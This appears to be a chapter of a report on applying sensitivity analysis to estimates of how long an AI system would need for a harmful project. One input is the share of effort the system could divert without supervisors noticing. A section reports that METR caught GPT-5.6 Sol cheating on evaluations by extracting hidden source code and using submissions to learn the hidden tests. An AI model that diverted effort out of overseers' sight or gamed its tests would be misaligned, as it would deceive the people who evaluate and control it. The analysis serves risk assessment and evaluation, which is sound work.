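A model that combined labour, waiting, failed attempts and interruptions would have a dozen or more uncertain inputs. Researchers can't study them all equally well, and errors in some would barely change the result. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in a model's answer. It can help modellers decide what to research next and readers decide which numbers are worth disputing.

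### Changing one input at a time

The labour model's formula is T = W / (N × V × F). Suppose a modeller is 90% confident in a range for each of the four inputs. The ranges below are illustrative and don't describe any real system.

Each input follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows the bell-shaped normal curve. The input is therefore as likely to be more than ten times its median as less than a tenth of it. It has a 5% chance each of falling below or above its range.

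With all four inputs at their middle values, the task takes 447 hours, or about 19 days. The simplest sensitivity analysis moves one input at a time to each end of its range and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input | 90% range | Middle value | Time at low end | Time at high end | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload W | 10,000 to 100,000 hours | 31,600 hours | 5.9 days | 59 days | 10 |
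| Copies N | 10 to 1,000 | 100 | 186 days | 1.9 days | 100 |
| Speed factor V | 5 to 100 | 22 | 83 days | 4.2 days | 20 |
| Share of effort F | 0.001 to 1 | 0.032 | 589 days | 14 hours | 1,000 |

F has the largest effect and W the smallest, which readers can check with a calculator. The method works for any model that can be rerun with a changed value, but it doesn't cover cases where two values are unusual at once. With F at 0.001 and only ten copies, the task would take 16 years, ten times as long as the longest time in the table.

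### Varying everything together

To see the full spread, the modeller has to let all four inputs vary at the same time. A Monte Carlo simulation would do this, but lognormal inputs also allow an exact calculation, because taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum:

log T = log W − log N − log V − log F

When independent quantities are added or subtracted, their variances (average squared distances from the mean) add. The four ranges span 1, 2, 1.3 and 3 orders of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The squares of these widths add up to 15.7, whose square root is just under 4. The 90% interval for T therefore spans about four orders of magnitude, from about 5 hours to 4.9 years, with a median of about 19 days.

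F accounts for 9 of the 15.7 in the sum of squares, or 57% of the variance in log time. N accounts for 25%, V for 11% and W for 6%.

In this example, the task takes less than a day 15% of the time, between 1 and 100 days 58% of the time, and more than 100 days 27% of the time. The median is therefore between 1 and 100 days, but the mean is 2.4 years because a few draws last for decades. The task would seem much slower if only the mean were reported than if only the median were.

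In 5% of the calculation's draws, F is above 1, which is impossible for a share of the system's effort. Setting those draws to 1 raises the low end of the interval from about 5 hours to about 6.

The variance shares also indicate how much a modeller would gain from better research. If research established that the workload was exactly 31,600 hours, the interval would still run from about 5 hours to 4.2 years. Establishing that F was exactly 0.032 would instead narrow it to between 23 hours and one year. Given these ranges, it would be more useful to find out how much of its effort a system could divert without anyone noticing than to settle the long-running argument about how many engineers worked on the SolarWinds attack.

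That advice depends on the ranges, though. If the modeller raises the top of the range for N from 1,000 to 30,000 (the number of agents that Anthropic reported on its main internal platform), N accounts for 51% of the variance and F for 38%. Variance shares reflect how uncertain the modeller is about each input, so they change when the modeller narrows or widens a range.

### When one input at a time misleads

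The two methods give the same ranking of the four inputs because, on a logarithmic scale, each input's effect doesn't depend on the values of the others. Many models don't have this property. In the manual example, for instance, the translation and the diagrams are each equally likely to take 5 or 15 days, and the typesetter waits for the slower of the two.

The effect of changing one input depends on the value of the other. When both start at 15 days, neither seems to matter, because shortening only one saves no time. But both seem to matter a great deal if they start at 5 days, since raising either one to 15 adds ten days.

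Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, avoid this by averaging over all the possible starting points. For a result Y and an input X, the first-order index is

Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

To calculate the first-order index of an input X, the modeller fixes X at one value, averages the output Y over all the other inputs, repeats this for the other values of X, and divides the variance of those averages by the total variance of Y. In the manual example, the average wait is 10 days when the translation is quick and 15 when it is slow. The variance of 10 and 15 is 6.25, and the total variance of the wait is 18.75, so the translation has a first-order index of one third. The diagrams also have an index of one third. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the translation and the diagrams.

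The total index measures an input's own effect plus its share in every interaction:

E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] / Var(Y)

The total index is two thirds for each input in the manual. An input with a total index close to zero is safe to ignore, but one with a low first-order index may not be, because it might matter a lot in combination with another input.

The indices also depend on whether the modeller measures the result in hours or in logarithms. In hours, F's first-order index in the labour model is about 4%, the other three are below 1%, and interactions make up the remaining 96%. The total index is 99% for F and 39% for W. These figures come mostly from rare draws in which several inputs are unfavourable at once and the task takes decades. The difference between 20 and 40 years dominates the variance in hours, but a defender cares far more about the difference between a day and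 a month. A logarithmic scale gives equal weight to doublings and halvings, so it is better suited to a question about response times.

### Inputs that move together

The calculation so far treats the four inputs as independent, but some of them probably aren't. A developer may find it harder to supervise each of a thousand copies than each of ten, in which case N and F would rise together. Because the formula multiplies N by F, this would make extreme results more likely.

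If N and F have a perfect positive correlation, the interval widens from about 4 orders of magnitude to about 5.3, while the median stays the same. The correlation then accounts for 43% of the variance in log time, and no rule for dividing that share between the two inputs is obviously correct.

A larger system might instead have to divert a smaller share of its work to escape attention, if supervisors notice the total amount diverted rather than the share. N and V may also move in opposite directions, because a developer can use the same chips to run many slow copies or fewer fast ones.

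| Assumption | 90% interval | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs independent | 5 hours to 4.9 years | 4.0 |
| N and F rise together | 1 hour to 22 years | 5.3 |
| F falls as N rises | 2 days to 170 days | 1.9 |
| V falls as N rises | 11 hours to 2.1 years | 3.2 |

Each correlation in the table is perfect, so realistic intervals would lie between these cases and the independent one. Even so, the sign of one correlation affects the width of the interval more than knowing any single input exactly would. A modeller who has no data on correlations should at least run the model with plausible positive and negative ones.

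### What more runs cannot fix

A simulation's answer varies from one run to the next because the draws are random. With 100 draws from the labour model, the estimated median would usually fall between about 9 and 37 days. With 10,000 draws it would usually fall between 17.4 and 19.9 days, and with a million between 18.5 and 18.8. A faster computer or a longer run allows more draws, which can make this sampling error as small as needed.

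More draws don't narrow the interval from 5 hours to 4.9 years. Only evidence about W, N, V and F can do that.

The interval doesn't account for structural uncertainty. Suppose the task also includes 90 days of laboratory work that nobody can speed up, and the formula leaves this out. The original model gives a 57% chance that the task is finished within 30 days, when the true chance is zero. Including the wait raises the median from 19 days to 109 and the low end of the interval from 5 hours to just over 90 days. Taking more draws from the original formula would not have revealed the omission, and neither would using new random seeds, which is how Luuk checked his simulation.

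Variance shares also measure only what the model includes, so a mechanism it leaves out has a Sobol index of zero, however important it is in reality.

A modeller can run several structures and see how far their answers differ. The three ways of raising an AI system's speed during a project gave answers that differed by a factor of only about 1.5. The three failure curves differed far more, putting the chance of success on a 10,000-hour task anywhere from practically zero to 1 in 257. With enough data, researchers can also test which structure predicts best. Nguyen and Fithian fitted several to part of METR's data and checked them against the rest. A curve that allowed difficulty to rise unevenly with human time predicted the held-out results better than METR's straight line. Nobody can run this test on catastrophic tasks, because there are no completed cases to hold out.

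### How far METR's figures move

Time horizons are among the few measured inputs available to modellers, and they are published with error intervals. But a main contributor to the original time-horizon paper wrote in a January note for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. The estimates also depend heavily on decisions that the raw data don't settle, as two later episodes show.

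In March 2026 the organisation corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The procedure had included a penalty on steep curves, so every fitted curve was slightly too flat. For strong systems, which pass most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

METR then looked for other choices that could matter as much (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose curve the data constrained least.

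| Choice | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 12.0 hours |
| The same, pretending that it passed every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| All tasks, with an adjustment for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Only private tasks, with the same adjustment | 5.3 hours |

The second row is the strangest, because better performance shortens the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the standard curve can fit these failures only by flattening, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without the failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours.

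The adjustment in the last two rows accounts for uncertainty in how long each task takes a person. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. To estimate the effect of this error, its analyst added more random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to the horizon with no error. The method is rough, and the analyst could not rule out any reduction in the horizon from 0% to 60%.

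In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) makes a correction in the opposite direction, which raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. It counts people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out when it averages completion times, and this makes the tasks look longer. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

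The doubling time of the horizons, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version that ErnestScribbler tried. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the growth rate stays the same. The level of the horizons is less certain than their growth rate, and a calculation of how long one system needs for one project relies on the level. A forecast of when some threshold will be reached relies partly on the growth rate.

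More data would reduce some of the uncertainty. For its Time Horizon 1.1 update, METR (2026) increased its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. However, of the 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, only five have measured completion times, and the other 26 have estimated ones. If estimators tend to guess too high, adding more tasks with estimated times would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

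### Scoring a system that cheats

The second episode concerns OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how the evaluators treat the runs in which it cheated.

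| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It judged from GPT-5.6 Sol's other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

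How to treat runs in which the system cheated depends on what the modeller wants to know. If a system fakes the result of one step in a long project, the step remains undone, so counting the run as a failure makes sense. But a system that finds an unintended way into a protected file has shown a skill that could be useful in a cyberattack. Discarding the runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most important to the estimate.

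The choice of scoring rule used to estimate an agent's horizon matters more when the work is divided into longer pieces. Suppose an agent with a constant failure rate has 10,000 hours of work to complete, and it checks each piece and repeats any that failed. With 16-hour pieces, it needs about 26,700 hours if its horizon is 11.3 hours and 10,400 if its horizon is 270 hours, a ratio of 2.6. With 80-hour pieces, it needs about 1.35 million and 12,300 hours respectively, a ratio of 110. A modeller who varied one input at a time, with the pieces fixed at 16 hours, would conclude that the scoring rule hardly mattered.

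### Asking experts

Many inputs have no measurements, so modellers ask people or use their own judgement. One danger is anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to the first number a person saw. The SolarWinds workload may be an example, because its figure of 200 engineers came from cutting Brad Smith's figure of 1,000. If Smith had said 5,000, the same reasoning might have led to 1,000, and the workload would have been 320,000 hours instead of 64,000 without any new evidence about the attackers. Modellers can reduce anchoring by collecting each expert's answer privately, before the expert sees the model's default value or anyone else's estimate.

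Experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. If a stated 90% range of 10,000 to 100,000 hours has only a 50% chance of containing the workload, a true 90% range would run from about 1,900 to 520,000 hours. Published estimates for past operations also vary widely, from 5,000 to 320,000 hours.

A larger panel may not solve the problem, because experts' errors can be correlated. When the errors are independent, the average of ten answers has a tenth of the variance of one answer. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because everyone has read the same papers and works with the same tools, the average has 55% of the variance. Ten experts then reduce the variance only as much as about 1.8 independent ones would, and a panel of any size does less than two would. Kokotajlo and Lifland had this problem with two methods that agreed closely but used the same factor from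 one survey of friends.

Infobae reports that METR discounted the polls of Anthropic's staff partly because people had put little effort into their answers. Careful forecasts can also be wrong. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected AI to help novices in the laboratory trial much more than it did. Their forecasts were about systems that already existed, with an answer due within months, so judgements about future superhuman systems are unlikely to be better.

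*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining written scenarios with expert estimates, because analysts can't assign a probability to a catastrophe that nobody has imagined. One group would write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and a group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the process would repeat. The proposal is modeled on a US government exercise in which insurance companies estimate their losses from an imaginary bombing, described down to the street corner and the wind direction.

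Carpenter and colleagues want the people who write a scenario to remain independent of those who estimate its likelihood and losses. The same separation would be useful for task durations, which their proposal doesn't cover. A writer who says that the system finishes its preparations "in three days" anchors everyone who later estimates the preparation time. The writer could instead list the steps and what each one has to wait for, and leave the times to people who had no part in writing the scenario. An engineer can estimate how long it takes to install a particular machine much more easily than how long a catastrophe takes.

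Adding steps to a scenario makes it easier to estimate but less likely to happen exactly as written. Each scenario also follows only one route, while an attacker could choose among several. Estimators therefore need many different scenarios, and the shortest of the resulting times may matter more than the average. Carpenter and colleagues expect structured stories to calm exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers, because an implausible step is easier to spot once it is written down.

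A smaller project, Gomez's *A Monte Carlo Simulation for estimating the risk of loss of control*, converted qualitative assessments of an AI model's dangerous abilities and of the safeguards against them into a range of likelihoods. In any such model, the rule that turns a rating such as "high" into a number is also an input, and modellers should vary it along with the others.

### Reporting an estimate

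To judge an estimate of 19 days, a reader needs to know what would change it. The report should give the median with its 90% interval, the range assumed for each input, and whether that range comes from measurements, experts or the modeller's guess. It should also say which inputs the modeller allowed to vary together. If a correlation is unknown, the report should show the result with and without it.

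Modellers should report results separately for each model structure. Suppose a modeller thinks it equally likely that the task does or doesn't include the 90-day laboratory wait. Averaging the two models gives a 28% chance of finishing within 30 days, but the chance is 57% without the wait and zero with it. The average hides how much the answer depends on the wait, and asking a laboratory specialist whether the wait is necessary could settle most of the question. METR set a good precedent with GPT-5.6 Sol when it published all three horizons with the rule behind each and declined to endorse any of them.

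The most useful addition is the value at which each input would reverse the conclusion. If the conclusion is that the task would take less than a month, or less than a year, the table shows how far each input would have to move from its middle value, with the others held at theirs, to make that conclusion false.

| Input | Middle value | Task takes 30 days | Task takes one year |
|---|---|---|---|
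| W | 31,600 hours | 50,900 hours | 619,000 hours |
| N | 100 | 62 | 5 |
| V | 22 | 14 | 1.1 |
| F | 0.032 | 0.020 | 0.0016 |

Every value in the 30-day column is well inside its assumed range, so a modest error in any one of the four inputs would overturn the claim that the task takes less than a month. The claim that it takes less than a year is more robust, because F is the only input that can overturn it by itself without leaving its range.

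The other assumptions need the same test, because their importance also depends on the deadline.

| Model | Chance of finishing within 30 days | Chance of finishing within one year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | 57% | 86% |
| N and F rise together | 55% | 79% |
| Independent inputs and a 90-day wait | 0% | 83% |

Someone deciding whether monthly reviews are frequent enough should first find out whether the wait would actually occur. For planning a response that takes a year, the wait hardly matters, and the link between the number of AI copies and the effort they can divert matters slightly more.
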